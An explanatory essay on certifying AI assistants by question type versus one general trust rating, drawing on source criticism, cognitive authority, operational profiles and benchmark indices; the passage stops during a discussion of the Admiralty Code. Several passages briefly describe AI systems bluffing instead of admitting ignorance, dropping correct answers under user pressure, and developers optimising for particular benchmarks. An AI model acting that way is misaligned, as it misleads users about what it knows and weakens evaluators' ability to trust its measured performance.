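# Should AI systems be certified by type of question or given one general trust rating?

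## What it means for reliability to depend on the question

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions in ordinary language on almost any subject. The same assistant will explain a tenancy agreement, suggest a dose of ibuprofen and find the bug in a piece of code. Its wrong answers can look much like its right ones, which makes errors hard to notice for a user who doesn't already know the answer.

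One remedy is for an outside assessor to test the assistant and publish the result. This could be one grade for the whole assistant or separate grades for law, medicine and code, much as a driving licence lists the classes of vehicle its holder may drive. The choice rests partly on an idea much older than computers: how far anyone can rely on a source depends on what they want to know from it.

*Reliability* is how often a source's answers are correct under stated conditions. *Credibility* is how far people believe a source, which can be more or less than its reliability justifies. For example, people may believe a confident quack more readily than a mumbling expert. A *question type* is a defined class of questions, such as drug doses for adults, for which an assessor measures reliability separately. A *general rating* is one score or grade meant to describe a system across all questions.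 A *certificate* is an assessor's statement that a named version of a system met a stated standard under stated conditions. A certificate can carry either a general rating or results by question type, so people who support certification still have to choose between them.

Scholars have not always distinguished reliability from credibility. *Credibility and Cognitive Authority of Information* (Rieh, 2009) lists accuracy, fairness and objectivity among the dozens of notions that researchers have used to define credibility. Rieh defines it by people's assessment of the information and insists that it does not reside in the source itself. Credibility therefore depends on the audience, and an assessor cannot measure it by testing only the source.

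### No good or bad sources

Source criticism is how historians work out what a document, an object or a witness can establish. Rigsarkivet's *Kildekritik* (2024), a fact sheet for pupils from the Danish National Archives, says that there are no good or bad sources, because everything depends on the question. Its example is the burning of witches in the sixteenth century. A farmer's wife's account of a burning she saw is a good source on how a burning took place but a bad one on how the accused defended herself, while the court book recording the trial is good on the defence and bad on the burning. An earlier version of the sheet, Rigsarkivet's *Kildekritik* (2015), calls this the source's "value" and adds that the pupil's question decides it. The history syllabus from Western Australia's School Curriculum and Standards Authority (SCSA) has much the same principle, with the example of a one-sided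 account that is useful for revealing the attitudes of its time.

A biased memoir is the classic example of a source whose reliability depends on the question. In *Apologie pour l'Histoire ou Métier d'Historien*, which he was writing in 1942, the French medievalist Marc Bloch discusses the memoirs of the duc de Saint-Simon, a nobleman at the court of Louis XIV. Saint-Simon's information about the events of the reign is often false, but his memoirs are superb evidence of how a great lord at that court thought. Bloch makes the same point about biographies of early medieval saints. At least three quarters of them can teach a historian nothing solid about the saints, but he finds them invaluable as evidence of the habits and beliefs of the age in which they were written.

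These examples are persuasive, but they show less about AI than they seem to. Bloch claims that a historian can infer Saint-Simon's outlook from what he wrote, including his false statements. He does not claim that Saint-Simon's *statements* become more accurate when the duke writes about himself instead of battles. Danish historians distinguish between using a text as an account (*beretning*), for what it relates, and as a relic (*levn*), for what its existence reveals. In Rigsarkivet's example, a letter with a nineteenth-century date that mentions mobile phones is worthless as evidence about the nineteenth century but good evidence about whoever forged it. The letter is not "reliable" about its forger in the sense of giving correct answers, because it contains no statements about the forger.

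People who consult an AI assistant nearly always want an account of the subject they ask about. Someone who asks for the maximum dose of ibuprofen wants to know the dose, not what a wrong answer would reveal about the assistant's training. The famous memoir therefore illustrates a use of sources that rarely arises with AI assistants.

The witch trial is a closer comparison, though it too needs some adjusting. The farmer's wife is a bad source on the defence mainly because she was not in the courtroom, so her account has a gap there. An AI assistant may also leave a gap by declining a question it cannot answer, but it may instead give a wrong answer.

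Another difference makes the principle apply more literally to AI than to archives. *Rethinking methodology*, a master's thesis on Danish historical theory, traces the "functional" view of sources to the later work of the historian Kristian Erslev, who put the research question at the centre of the method. In a 1978 textbook in that tradition, Jørgen Fink, Jens Christian Manniche and Helge Paludan taught that the content of a source is fixed beforehand and only its use depends on the question. That is true of a court book, but a language model composes its text after the question arrives, so the question helps to cause the answer. Accuracy could therefore vary from one kind of question to another, though only tests of actual systems can show how much it does.

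### Authority within a sphere

Information scientists reached a similar principle by asking whom people believe. They usually start from *Second-Hand Knowledge* (1983) by Patrick Wilson, a librarian and philosopher at Berkeley. Wilson studied what he called *cognitive authority*, influence on a person's thinking that the person would consciously recognise as proper. *Cognitive Authority, Expertise, and the Conspiracist Mindset* (Blechinger, 2023) collects the main passages. Authority in this sense is a relationship between at least two people, so the last person on earth could be an expert but not an authority. It comes in degrees and holds within a sphere of interest, so someone who speaks with authority on questions inside the sphere may have none outside it. For example, a patient may defer to a cardiologist about statins and ignore the same cardiologist's views on pensions.

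The philosopher Thomas Grundmann grants that one person's epistemic superiority over another (roughly, being better placed to know) is always relative to a domain. But *Epistemic interdependence or epistemic hierarchy* (2023) points out that his definition of an authority then appeals to superior reasoning competences without limiting them to a domain. People who call a model "smart" can similarly infer good judgment in general from good performance on some tasks. That inference may sometimes be sound, but it needs evidence.

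Wilson also thought that the highest degree of authority includes the authority to decide how far one's own sphere reaches. Blechinger applies this to QAnon, the conspiracy movement whose followers treated an anonymous poster called "Q" as authoritative on any subject Q raised. An AI assistant is very different, but it too takes questions on nearly everything, and a user who judges its sphere by what it is willing to answer will end up with a very large one. If AI systems were certified by question type, an outsider would set that boundary.

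Rieh's summary of Wilson gives one reason people need an outsider's judgment of a source. They seldom test an authority's knowledge directly, because they consult it to find out what they do not know. Instead, they consider who wrote the text, who published or endorsed it, what kind of text it is, and whether it sounds plausible. They can always judge plausibility, but fluent prose does well on that test. A certificate would strengthen the test of endorsement by applying the rule central to Wilson's account, that people can trust those whom their trusted authorities trust.

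Wilson's spheres mark where people defer to a source, which doesn't establish that the source is correct there, as an assessor needs to know. One of Wilson's examples of an expert is an expert in astrology. Clients may give an astrologer great authority on love and money and none on plumbing. Their trust would be specific to the topic even if none of the astrologer's predictions came true.

### Twenty activists in Tampere

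Writers who want empirical support for the principle usually quote a Finnish interview study, Savolainen's *Media credibility and cognitive authority. The case of seeking orienting information* (2007). Savolainen interviewed twenty environmental activists in Tampere in August and September 2005, for about an hour each. He found them mainly through the mailing lists of local environmental associations, assuming that activists look for information regularly and can talk about how they do it. By "orienting information" he meant information people use to keep up with daily events. The interviews covered, among other things, what the activists did when their sources contradicted each other.

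Nine of the twenty found it difficult to name a most credible medium. They could not say definitively whether, for example, a newspaper was more credible than the Internet when the two conflicted, and often replied "it depends". The other eleven had a general preference. Four relied most on material from environmental associations, three on people they knew personally, two on e-mail discussion, one on an intranet and one on a newspaper.

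In the discussion at the end of the paper, Savolainen concludes that "most people" have difficulty judging credibility in a general sense, but only nine of the twenty interviewees did. Savolainen may have had more than the count in mind. One interviewee relied most on an intranet "but not always", and the interviewees in general recognised no absolute authority to turn to when sources conflicted. But a person who hedges a general preference still has one, and by the paper's own figures a small majority of the interviewees did.

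Surveys that Savolainen reviews earlier in the paper also give some reason to doubt "most people". In a German survey from the late 1990s, Wolfgang Schweiger asked Web users which medium they would trust if reports of the same news conflicted. About 77% would trust newspapers over the Web, and 72% would trust television over the Web. A survey question pushes people towards an answer more than a relaxed interview does, so the two results need not contradict each other. Still, it seems that many people will give a source a general rating when asked.

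The activists' comments on particular cases support the principle better. One would rely more on Amnesty for human rights because Amnesty specialises in them, which matches Wilson's sphere of interest almost word for word. Short factual reports of the damage from Hurricane Katrina could seem highly credible, while longer articles on who was to blame drew more suspicion. One interviewee complained that the local daily, *Aamulehti*, had speculated about no fewer than ten wolves near the city, when there were one or two at most. This interviewee trusted local hunters more, along with the national daily *Helsingin Sanomat*, which had consulted researchers and reported no more than three.

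Perhaps the interviewee was right. Savolainen studied what people believe and why, so he did not count the wolves. Some of the reasons he recorded have little to do with accuracy. Several activists distrusted *Aamulehti* for its politics, and one said of the association's own members, "I do rely on us!" Savolainen calls the study exploratory and notes the small number of participants. It is a respectable study of credibility, but others have used it to support a claim about reliability.

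### Three claims

The slogan that reliability depends on the question can mean at least three things:

1. People's trust in a source varies by topic.
2. A source's accuracy varies by topic.
3. No source is reliable in general.

Savolainen's interviews offer modest evidence, from a small and unusual group, that people's trust in a source varies by topic. They offer no evidence that a source's accuracy does, since the study didn't check any source's accuracy, and neither claim implies the other. People could vary their trust in a source that is equally accurate on every topic, or give the same trust across topics to a source that is excellent on tax and hopeless on medicine. An assessor of AI systems should worry about the second mistake.

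The third claim is the most sweeping, and it does not follow from the second, though people often treat it as if it did. Suppose *r(q)* is a source's reliability on question type *q*, and *s* is the standard it has to meet. The second claim is that *r(q)* varies by type. Calling a source reliable in general, in a demanding sense, means that *r(q)* is at least *s* for every type. Both can be true at once. For example, if the standard is 95%, an imaginary assistant might answer 96% of law questions, 99% of medical questions and 97.5% of coding questions correctly. Its accuracy varies, but it meets the standard on every type, so a user would only need to know that it had passed.

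Suppose a second imaginary assistant scores 99.5% in law, 94% in medicine and 99% in code. If the three subjects count equally, both assistants average 97.5%, and a general rating based on the average would give them the same grade, even though only the second one fails a subject. So the choice of certificate depends much more on whether the scores in any subject fall below the standard than on whether they vary.

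The accuracy required may also vary by subject. An assistant that is right 97% of the time on every subject might be good enough for film trivia but not nearly good enough for drug doses. An assessor would then have a reason to report by subject even though the assistant's accuracy was the same across subjects.

Historians do not act as if the third claim were true. On the same sheet where it denies that there are good and bad sources, Rigsarkivet tells pupils that a story is more likely to be distorted the more people it has passed through, and that statements against an author's own interest are, other things being equal, more reliable than statements in its favour. These rules of thumb apply to sources in general, and some older manuals go further, allowing a historian to trust a whole source once enough of it has checked out. The slogan is sensibly read as a warning against assuming that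 a source good for one purpose will be good for another, which still allows for someone to check and find that a particular source is good for both.

A report that an AI system does better in law than in medicine would not be enough to justify separate certificates, because almost any test will show some variation between subjects. The gaps would have to be wide enough to put some question types below their standard while the general rating still looked acceptable. The results would have to come from one named version tested under the same conditions, since a gap between law and medicine might otherwise reflect a difference between two versions or two ways of marking. The gaps would also have to reappear on fresh questions of the same type, because users will not ask the ones in the test. Defenders of a general rating would have to show that one number predicts performance across question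 types closely enough that no serious weakness goes unnoticed.

Even wide and stable gaps in reliability between question types would help only people who can tell which type their question is and who act on the label. Measuring accuracy won't settle whether people do this, because it is a matter of credibility.

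## The case for certifying by type of question

The main argument for certifying by type of question is that a general rating depends on the mix of questions in the test. The rating averages a system's results over all the questions, so whoever writes the test decides how much medicine, law or code counts by choosing how many questions to include on each. A user who asks a different mix of questions can get much better or worse results than the rating suggests.

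Software engineers faced this problem long before AI assistants existed. In *Quantifying Software Validation*, Musa and Ackerman (1989) asked how anyone could know that a program worked when nobody could test every possible input. They proposed finding out which inputs users will supply and how often, drawing test cases in the same proportions, and using statistics to estimate how often the program will fail in service. They called these inputs and their relative frequencies the program's *operational profile*. For an AI assistant, the operational profile is the share of each type of question a given user asks, so a programmer's might be nine-tenths code while a pharmacist's might contain none.

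### Why an average holds only for one mix

Let *w(t)* be the share of a user's questions that are of type *t*, and let *r(t)* be the system's reliability on that type. Pick one of the user's questions at random. The chance that it is of type *t* and that the system answers it correctly is *w(t)* × *r(t)*. If every question belongs to exactly one type, adding up these products gives the chance of a correct answer overall:

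*R* = Σ *w(t)* × *r(t)*

The assessor can measure the *r(t)* terms by testing the system, but the *w(t)* terms describe the user. A general rating still needs values for them, so it uses the shares of each question type that happened to be in the test.

Suppose system A is right on 96% of coding questions and 70% of medical ones, while system B is right on 88% of both.

| Mix of questions | System A | System B |
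|---|---|---|
| Test: 80% coding, 20% medical | 90.8% | 88% |
| Half coding, half medical | 83% | 88% |
| Clinic: 10% coding, 90% medical | 72.6% | 88% |

The two systems are the same in every row of the table. A scores almost three points higher than B on the test, but a clinic that bought A because of that rating would get 274 wrong answers per thousand, compared with 120 from B.

With only two types, the formula for A simplifies to 70 + 26*w, where *w* is the share of coding questions. The 26 is the gap between A's two scores, so A's rating can vary by up to 26 points depending on the mix. B scores the same on both types, so its rating is the same for everyone. A rates higher than B only when *w* is above about 69%, so it is the better choice only for people who ask mostly about code.

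A buyer may also learn little about a system's accuracy on a particular subject from its general rating. Suppose the clinic knows only that A scored 90.8% on a test that was one-fifth medical. A got 9.2% of the whole test wrong, so its accuracy on the medical questions could be anywhere from 54%, if all its errors were on those questions, to 100%, if none were. If a subject made up less than 9.2% of the test, A could have got every question on it wrong and still earned the same rating.

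One solution is to test each system on the user's own mix of questions. For acceptance tests, in which a buyer checks a supplier's claims, Musa and Ackerman say the two sides should agree on an operational profile beforehand. That is sensible for a telephone exchange with one buyer, but a popular assistant has millions of users and no single profile to agree on. Certifying by type instead has the assessor measure *r(t)*, which users can't easily measure themselves, and each user supply *w(t)*, which the assessor can't know.

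### The same sum with real models

*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) applies the weighted sum to language models at two levels. It first combines the results for narrow types of question, such as Python problems, into a figure for each domain, such as coding. It then combines the domain figures into one for the whole model. The same results can therefore serve a vendor who cares about every domain, a programmer who cares about code and a developer who cares only about Python.

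They tested four models on two sets of coding problems and two sets of reading-comprehension questions, BoolQ and RACE-H. BoolQ has yes-or-no questions about short passages, and RACE-H has multiple-choice questions at high-school level. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, scored 90.9% on BoolQ and 55.2% on RACE-H. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90.0% and 84.0%. The researchers then varied the share of RACE-H questions from 10% to 90%. Based on the raw scores, this change lowers GPT-4o's overall score from about 87% to 59%, but Sonnet 4.5's only from about 89% to 85%. GPT-4o therefore behaves like system A, while Sonnet 4.5 behaves much more like system B.

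The GPT-4o figure may be wrong. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller and cheaper model from the same company, scored 82.0% on RACE-H, and it would be strange for the larger model to score only 55.2%. The paper's description of its own plots also contradicts that figure, because it places GPT-4o above GPT-4o-mini on those questions. In addition, the researchers chose the mixes for illustration and did not measure anyone's use. The example therefore demonstrates well how the sum works, but it is weak evidence about GPT-4o.

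Getting the mix of question types wrong does not always cause a large error, either. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues also ran a simulation with the true overall reliability set at 58.60%. When the test sets were large, a simple estimate that ignored the true mix and weighted each type by the size of its test set came out at 59.07%. Few buyers would care about a difference of about half a percentage point. The argument for separate certificates holds only when both reliability differs between types and users' mix of questions differs from the test's.

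Where both are present, the harm grows with use. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues define reliability as the chance of completing a given number of future tasks without failure. If questions arrive independently from the same mix, that chance is *R* raised to the power of the number of questions. In the clinic, system A would answer ten questions without an error about 4% of the time, and system B about 28% of the time. On the test's mix of questions, A would do so 38% of the time, so a buyer relying on the general rating would expect roughly nine times as many error-free runs as A would achieve in the clinic.

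### Reliability for a particular user

Zhao (2026) draws a stronger conclusion from the same tradition in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, arguing that it makes little sense to ask how reliable a program is until someone has said who will use it and for what. Engineering standards define reliability as performing as required, without failure, for a stated time under stated conditions. Two people can run the same program, and one may often enter inputs that make it fail while the other almost never does. Zhao also worked on the GPT-4o comparison, so the two papers are not independent.

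Zhao's best illustration is a study of nine large IBM software products. About a third of the faults each caused a failure, on average, only once in 5,000 years of running. Removing a hundred of these faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2. A long list of faults can therefore matter less than a short one, depending on how people use the program. Similarly, an assistant could be very bad at answering questions about medieval coinage without affecting a clinic's work.

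This supports a division by type, but Zhao argues that a user's operational profile is only part of what an assessment needs. Users also differ in what they count as a failure. An assistant that declines to name a dose fails a doctor who needs the figure but may serve an anxious parent well. People also phrase the same question differently. Zhao cites an experiment by Melanie Sclar and colleagues in which the accuracy of an older model, LLaMA-2-13B, differed by up to 76 percentage points between prompt formats with the same meaning. This extreme case does not show how often real users happen to use a bad format. But if nurses and patients phrase their questions differently, one score for "medical questions" could be wrong for both.

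Zhao gives the invented example of an assistant that answers customers' billing questions. The assessor judges whole conversations about disputed bills, since a dispute may take several exchanges to settle. A serious failure is materially wrong advice, disclosure of private account details or a false report that the dispute is settled. The company will accept the assistant only if the assessor can be 95% confident that fewer than 2.5% of conversations end in a serious failure. The assessor estimates the rate at 1.8%, but the upper limit at 95% confidence is 2.9%, so the assistant does not pass. The true rate may still be below 2.5%, but Zhao puts the burden of proof on the system.

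A certificate for "billing questions" is crude by comparison, because it would apply to many companies with different customers and different ideas of a serious failure. The weighted sum has the same problem, because *r(t)* is itself an average over everything inside type *t*. A score for medicine depends on the test's mix of questions about drug doses and sprained ankles, just as a general rating depends on its share of medical questions. BoolQ and RACE-H both test reading comprehension, and most people listing subjects would have put them under one heading. Anyone who rejects the general rating because it is an average must also reject the subject score, and then the score for each part of the subject.

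Certifying by type can be defended if the types are narrow enough that the differences remaining within them rarely put a user's results below the standard, even if the certified number isn't exact for every user. Zhao's fuller assessment would be better for a hospital that can pay for one, but most people who ask an assistant about a rash will never commission one. Zhao is also proposing a research programme and says that nobody has yet validated the parts working together.

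### Ratings by subject in medicine and on Wikipedia

Medicine already certifies by subject. In the United States, a state licence allows a doctor to practise medicine in general. Separate boards certify doctors in specialties such as paediatrics, anaesthesiology and dermatology, after years of further training and an examination. A hospital hiring an anaesthetist wants to see the certificate in anaesthesiology, and a high average across all of medicine would do little to reassure it.

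The comparison with medicine only partly supports separate certificates. Doctors hold a general licence as well as a specialty certificate, so medicine combines a general minimum with ratings by subject. A specialty certificate records training and examination results, not how often a doctor decides correctly. Doctors' skills also become uneven in a predictable way, because they spend years on one specialty and don't practise the others. A company may train an AI system on every subject at once, so the system's weak spots need not follow the boundaries of the medical boards or any other existing list.

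Wikipedia's editors have built something closer to the proposal. They keep a public list of sources whose reliability they have repeatedly argued about, with ratings such as "generally reliable", "no consensus" and "generally unreliable". In the 2025 version, *Reliable sources/Perennial sources/1*, the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, has three entries. The editors rate it generally reliable on most topics, including American hate groups, generally unreliable on the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, and "no consensus" on antisemitism where Israel and Zionism are not involved. The Turkish state news agency Anadolu has two entries, with a lower rating for controversial topics and international politics than for general topics.

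The editors divide some sources by author or date when those matter more than topic. The travel site Atlas Obscura gets a good rating for articles by professional writers and a bad one for "places" pages, which any user can edit. The technology site CNET is rated separately for different periods, with the lowest rating starting in November 2022, when it began publishing AI-generated articles. An assessor of AI systems would need similar freedom, since reliability may differ more between two versions of a model than between one version's answers on law and medicine.

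Most sources on Wikipedia's perennial sources list, *Reliable sources/Perennial sources*, have only one rating, however. The page that runs from *112 Ukraine* to *Axios* covers 41 sources, and only four have more than one entry. Several of the others carry a restriction in the notes. For example, the editors consider the insurance broker Aon reliable for weather-related articles, and Ars Technica for science and technology. In 2022, the full wording of the list's top rating was "Generally reliable in its areas of expertise". Even so, editors who constantly judge sources and are free to split any rating seem to do so only when a source's record is uneven enough to cause trouble.

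They have good reasons for their restraint. The debate that led to the ADL's separate ratings involved about 120 editors and lasted two months. The resulting boundary is hard to apply, because an editor must decide whether a claim about antisemitism concerns Israel before knowing which rating to use. The ratings also come from discussion. Editors bring examples of errors, but nobody counts the mistakes in a random sample of an outlet's articles, so the list is better evidence of credibility among experienced editors than of reliability. It shows that ratings by topic are workable, at least for people used to checking them.

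### Publishing the average with its parts

Critics may reply that none of this requires separate certificates. An assessor could publish the general rating alongside a score for each subject, and the clinic could look up the score for medicine. Some testers already publish results by subject, as with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge.

Much of this objection is right. The clinic in the example needs to know that A scores 70% in medicine, and it doesn't matter whether that number appears on its own certificate or in a table. Publishing the average as well does no harm, provided the assessor also publishes the mix of questions behind it.

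A certificate also involves a standard, though, and someone has to decide which scores it applies to. Suppose the pass mark is 85%. If it applies to the average, A passes with 90.8%, and its makers can truthfully tell the clinic that it is certified, even with its 70% for medicine printed on the certificate. If it applies to each type, A passes for code and fails for medicine. The published scores are the same either way, but only the second certificate shows whether A meets the standard for the clinic's medical questions.

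The subject scores that make up an average may also rest on very few questions. If 200 questions on a 1,000-question test are about medicine, a score of 70% on them has a margin of error of about six percentage points. With the same score on a subject with only 20 questions, the margin is about 20 points. The overall rating can therefore be precise while the score for the subject a particular user needs is very uncertain. An assessor who has to certify each type must ask enough questions about each, or admit that a type remains untested. Wikipedia's editors explain that a source's absence from their list means only that they have not repeatedly discussed it, and that it may be excellent or terrible.

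### Systems that are good at everything

Separate certificates may also seem pointless for a system that meets the standard on every type, like the imaginary assistant that passed in law, medicine and code. Its weighted average cannot fall below its lowest score, whatever the mix of questions, so one pass would be valid for the clinic, the programmer and everyone else, as long as they all need the same standard. System B meets any standard up to 88% on every type. Sonnet 4.5 would pass both reading tests if the standard were 80%, but not both if it were 85%.

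Defenders of separate certificates should accept that a long list of identical passes would give users no more information than a single line. But that line would have to report the lowest score or state that the system passed on every type, and a conventional general rating does neither. The assessor would also still have to test every type for each new version, unless results on some types predict results on the others well enough to make the extra tests unnecessary.

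## The case for one general rating

People who favour one general rating can reply that a system's results on some types of question predict its results on the rest. They can accept that every system does better on some types than on others, as long as the same types are hard for nearly every system and a better system is better on more or less all of them. A buyer could then estimate how well a system would do in law or medicine from its general rating and a table of how hard each subject is.

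### One number per model, two per test

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, is a rating of this kind. It combines results from many benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks for comparing models. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method. They give each model a capability, *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty, *D*, and a slope, *α*. The predicted score is:

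score = σ(*α* × (*C* − *D*))

Here σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)), which converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it, and the slope determines how quickly scores rise as capability increases above that level.

A computer finds the values that best fit the scores models have already received, and it doesn't need a score for every model on every benchmark. Examiners can compare pupils who sat different exams in the same way, provided the exams have enough pupils in common. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the 6,802 possible pairs. From these they estimated 255 numbers, one per model and two per benchmark, which are enough to predict a score for every pair, whereas separate certificates would require measuring each pair.

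Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives an example of two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. They are WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract pattern puzzles. The scale is arbitrary, and Epoch fixes it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
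| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

A model can score 14 points higher on one benchmark than on another without having any special ability in what it tests, so uneven scores alone don't refute the case for a general rating.

Because every slope in the formula is positive, a model with a higher capability should score higher on every benchmark. Under the formula, the clinic in the previous section would never have to choose between one system that was better at code and another that was better at medicine.

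Ho and colleagues write that the assumption that one number can cleanly capture a model's capabilities "is of course not the case", and that they adopt it mainly for simplicity. They also found that some Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-Bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. They call this weak evidence that the two companies optimise for different skills.

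Still, the formula does well for something so simple. On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, its predictions account for an average of 71% of the variation in scores, though the formula was fitted using those same scores. A harder test used "time horizons", which measure the longest tasks, in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. The capability number accounted for 85% of the variation in time horizons (on a logarithmic scale), compared with a median of 62% for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data.

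Some of this success probably comes from the large differences between old models and new ones. A clinic usually chooses among the current leading models, rather than between an old one and a new one like GPT-4 and GPT-5. When Ho and colleagues wrote, the ten most capable models were within about 0.2 units of each other on a scale where the frontier was rising by 0.55 units a year. When general ratings are that close, a modest strength in one subject could easily matter more than the difference in ratings.

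An ECI value also doesn't measure reliability. Epoch AI says absolute values mean nothing by themselves, so a pharmacist couldn't tell from a certificate stating "ECI 150" how often the system gets a dose right. Calculating that from the formula would require a difficulty and a slope for dosage questions, and therefore a benchmark of dosage questions. Similarly, the general index contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so Epoch had to add 34 to produce a separate index for that field.

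Epoch also publishes indices for mathematics and software engineering. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that a model with a maths ECI of 160 and a general ECI of 155 does as well on maths benchmarks as a typical model with a general ECI of 160. A five-point difference can be large, as the ARC-AGI scores in the table show.

### The number that buyers watch

The testing firm Artificial Analysis builds its Intelligence Index more simply, as a weighted average. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 5.0.1 combines nine tests in four categories, each worth 25%: knowledge work, coding, science and general. The firm warns that the index may not apply to every use, but is confident that no other existing metric is a more useful synthesis.

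VentureBeat, a technology news site, reports that developers and business buyers follow the firm's rankings closely. Such rankings save time, because a buyer comparing ten models reads ten numbers instead of the two hundred results that certificates for twenty question types would produce. An average also suits buyers who cannot say what mix of questions they will have. For a public library that offers an assistant to all its visitors, the average score on a broad test may be the best available estimate of how well the assistant will answer them.

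That convenience matters less when the leading models score nearly the same. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that the gap between top models is shrinking and that competition is moving towards cost, reliability and real-world usefulness.

The way the score is calculated also keeps changing. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded three tests, removed one and changed the weights. A minor update in August, mainly to the models that grade the answers, moved one model's score by 2.7 points. In September the firm dropped a science test that models had saturated, added two others and gave more weight to private tests to prevent gaming. A firm that ranks models has to make such changes, because the best models end up with similar scores on old tests. But the changes are awkward for a certificate, because a pass mark of 60 would have meant something different after each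 revision.

Artificial Analysis publishes six professional indices, including legal, medical, finance and engineering, and its *Capability Indexes Methodology* shows that they largely reweight the same tests. Questions on legal knowledge make up 30% of the legal index, and AA-Briefcase, a test of long office projects, makes up 25%. AA-Briefcase also makes up 25% of the medical index and 30% of the finance index.

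Defenders of a general rating could take this as support, since the firm evidently thinks lawyers, doctors and accountants need many of the same skills from an AI system. But the weights come from a classification of work activities, and they aren't evidence that a system's success on office projects predicts whether it will get a limitation period or a drug interaction right.

### Questions that fit no type

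The weighted sum in the previous section assumed that every question belongs to exactly one type, but many real questions don't. For example, one sample task in Artificial Analysis' *Legal Index* is both a legal question and a business question. The task is to advise a startup whose new feature may fall under unsettled state privacy rules, explain the trade-offs in each jurisdiction and recommend how to launch.

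Separate certificates can overstate a system's reliability on questions that span several subjects. Suppose a question requires one medical step and one legal step, and the system gets each right 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, it gets both right only about 90% of the time. The system could therefore be certified at 95% in both medicine and law but fall short of 95% on questions that combine them. A general test can measure performance on such questions directly, but only if it includes them. Averaging scores from separate medical and legal questions would have the same flaw as separate certificates.

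A better argument for a general rating is that it can help with new questions. People will ask about a newly approved drug or a new law before any assessor has written a test on it, and a system's general record is then a sensible starting point. Ho and colleagues suggest that their method could help forecast scores on benchmarks with few results. But they advise checking first that specialised skills don't matter much for the benchmark, and say that its own results may be a better guide. A general rating is most useful where nobody has tested the question type, and becomes less useful as specific results come in.

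### Choosing which exams to sit

Developers could seek certificates only in subjects where their systems do well. A reader who sees certificates in law, coding and finance may not notice that medicine is missing. Epoch faces a similar problem because developers may report only their flattering benchmark results. To offset this, Epoch runs its own tests and collects results from independent leaderboards, which publish both good and bad scores.

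Selective certification also rewards luck. Suppose the standard is 85% and a system's true reliability is 83% on each of twenty question types, so it deserves no certificates. With 200 test questions per type, it has about a one-in-four chance of reaching 85% on any given type. Its developer can expect about five certificates and need not mention the fifteen failures. On a single test of all 4,000 questions, the system would have less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing.

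This is a serious argument against letting developers choose what to disclose, but it doesn't require a general rating. An assessor could demand a safety margin above the standard, as in Zhao's billing example, and publish every result, leaving a blank for each question type the developer didn't submit.

A general rating can also misrepresent what a system can do. Epoch warns that its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) can overestimate models whose developers optimise for particular benchmarks, and that a highly specialised model may receive a low ECI despite being very capable in its field. A system that is excellent at tax law and nothing else would get a low general rating, even though a tax adviser might want exactly that system.

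### Habits that may cross subjects

Some traits may depend more on the AI system than on the subject. An assistant that rarely admits ignorance might bluff about both tax and drug doses. One that drops a correct answer when the user objects might do so on any topic. If so, a single measurement would be enough to warn every user, and repeating it for twenty certificates would waste money.

AI systems differ in how willing they are to abstain. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* reports that on AA-Omniscience, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview answered 54% of questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 88%, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 answered 43% correctly and had a hallucination rate of 58%. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not fully correct, so Gemini answered about 40% of all questions wrong and Claude about 33%. Leaving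 aside partly correct answers, Gemini abstained on about 6% of questions and Claude on about 24%. When they answered, both were right about 57% of the time.

Newer models have overtaken these two, but the comparison shows that a system can get more questions right mainly by attempting more of them. The figures are averages, so they don't show whether either model was equally willing to abstain in every subject. Claude might have abstained often in law and hardly ever in medicine. To find out, a tester would have to compare hallucination rates by subject, using questions of similar difficulty. To test for yielding to pressure, the tester could raise the same objections to correct answers in several subjects and see whether the same systems gave way in each.

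Even a trait that is the same in every subject may need to be reported separately. The current Intelligence Index gives 10% weight to AA-Omniscience accuracy and 5% to avoiding hallucinations. At those weights, Gemini's lead in accuracy would be worth 1.1 points and Claude's lower hallucination rate 1.5 points. These would nearly cancel out, so a buyer looking only at the total would see neither difference.

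Avoiding hallucinations may matter more in some subjects than in others. Artificial Analysis weights it at 15% in its legal index, 10% in its medical index and 5% in its strategy and operations index.

### Historians, spies and newspapers

People rated sources in general long before AI systems existed. Some nineteenth-century historians followed the rule that if outside authorities confirm parts of a source, and nobody can check the rest, a historian may trust all of it. This is reasonable if the confirmed parts resemble the others, but often they don't, because outside authorities tend to cover public events, while the unconfirmed parts may concern private conversations. A French manual of 1898, which later writers partly credit for the rule, is much stricter. It describes sorting authors into trustworthy and suspect as an instinct to resist, since any statement in a document may be false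 even if the others are accurate.

The rule also applies only where checking is impossible. Unlike a historian studying a dead chronicler, an assessor can ask an AI system another thousand questions about medicine. The precedent therefore supports relying on a general record for new questions, which nobody has had time to test, but it does not justify skipping tests that an assessor could run.

Military intelligence keeps a general grade for each source but adds a separate grade for each report. Under the Admiralty Code, which British naval intelligence developed during the Second World War, an officer grades the source from A (completely reliable) to E (unreliable), or F if it has no record to judge. The officer also grades the report's "credibility", meaning how likely it is to be true, from 1 (confirmed) to 5 (improbable), or 6 if its truth is impossible to judge. A confirmed report from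 a known liar is therefore graded E1.

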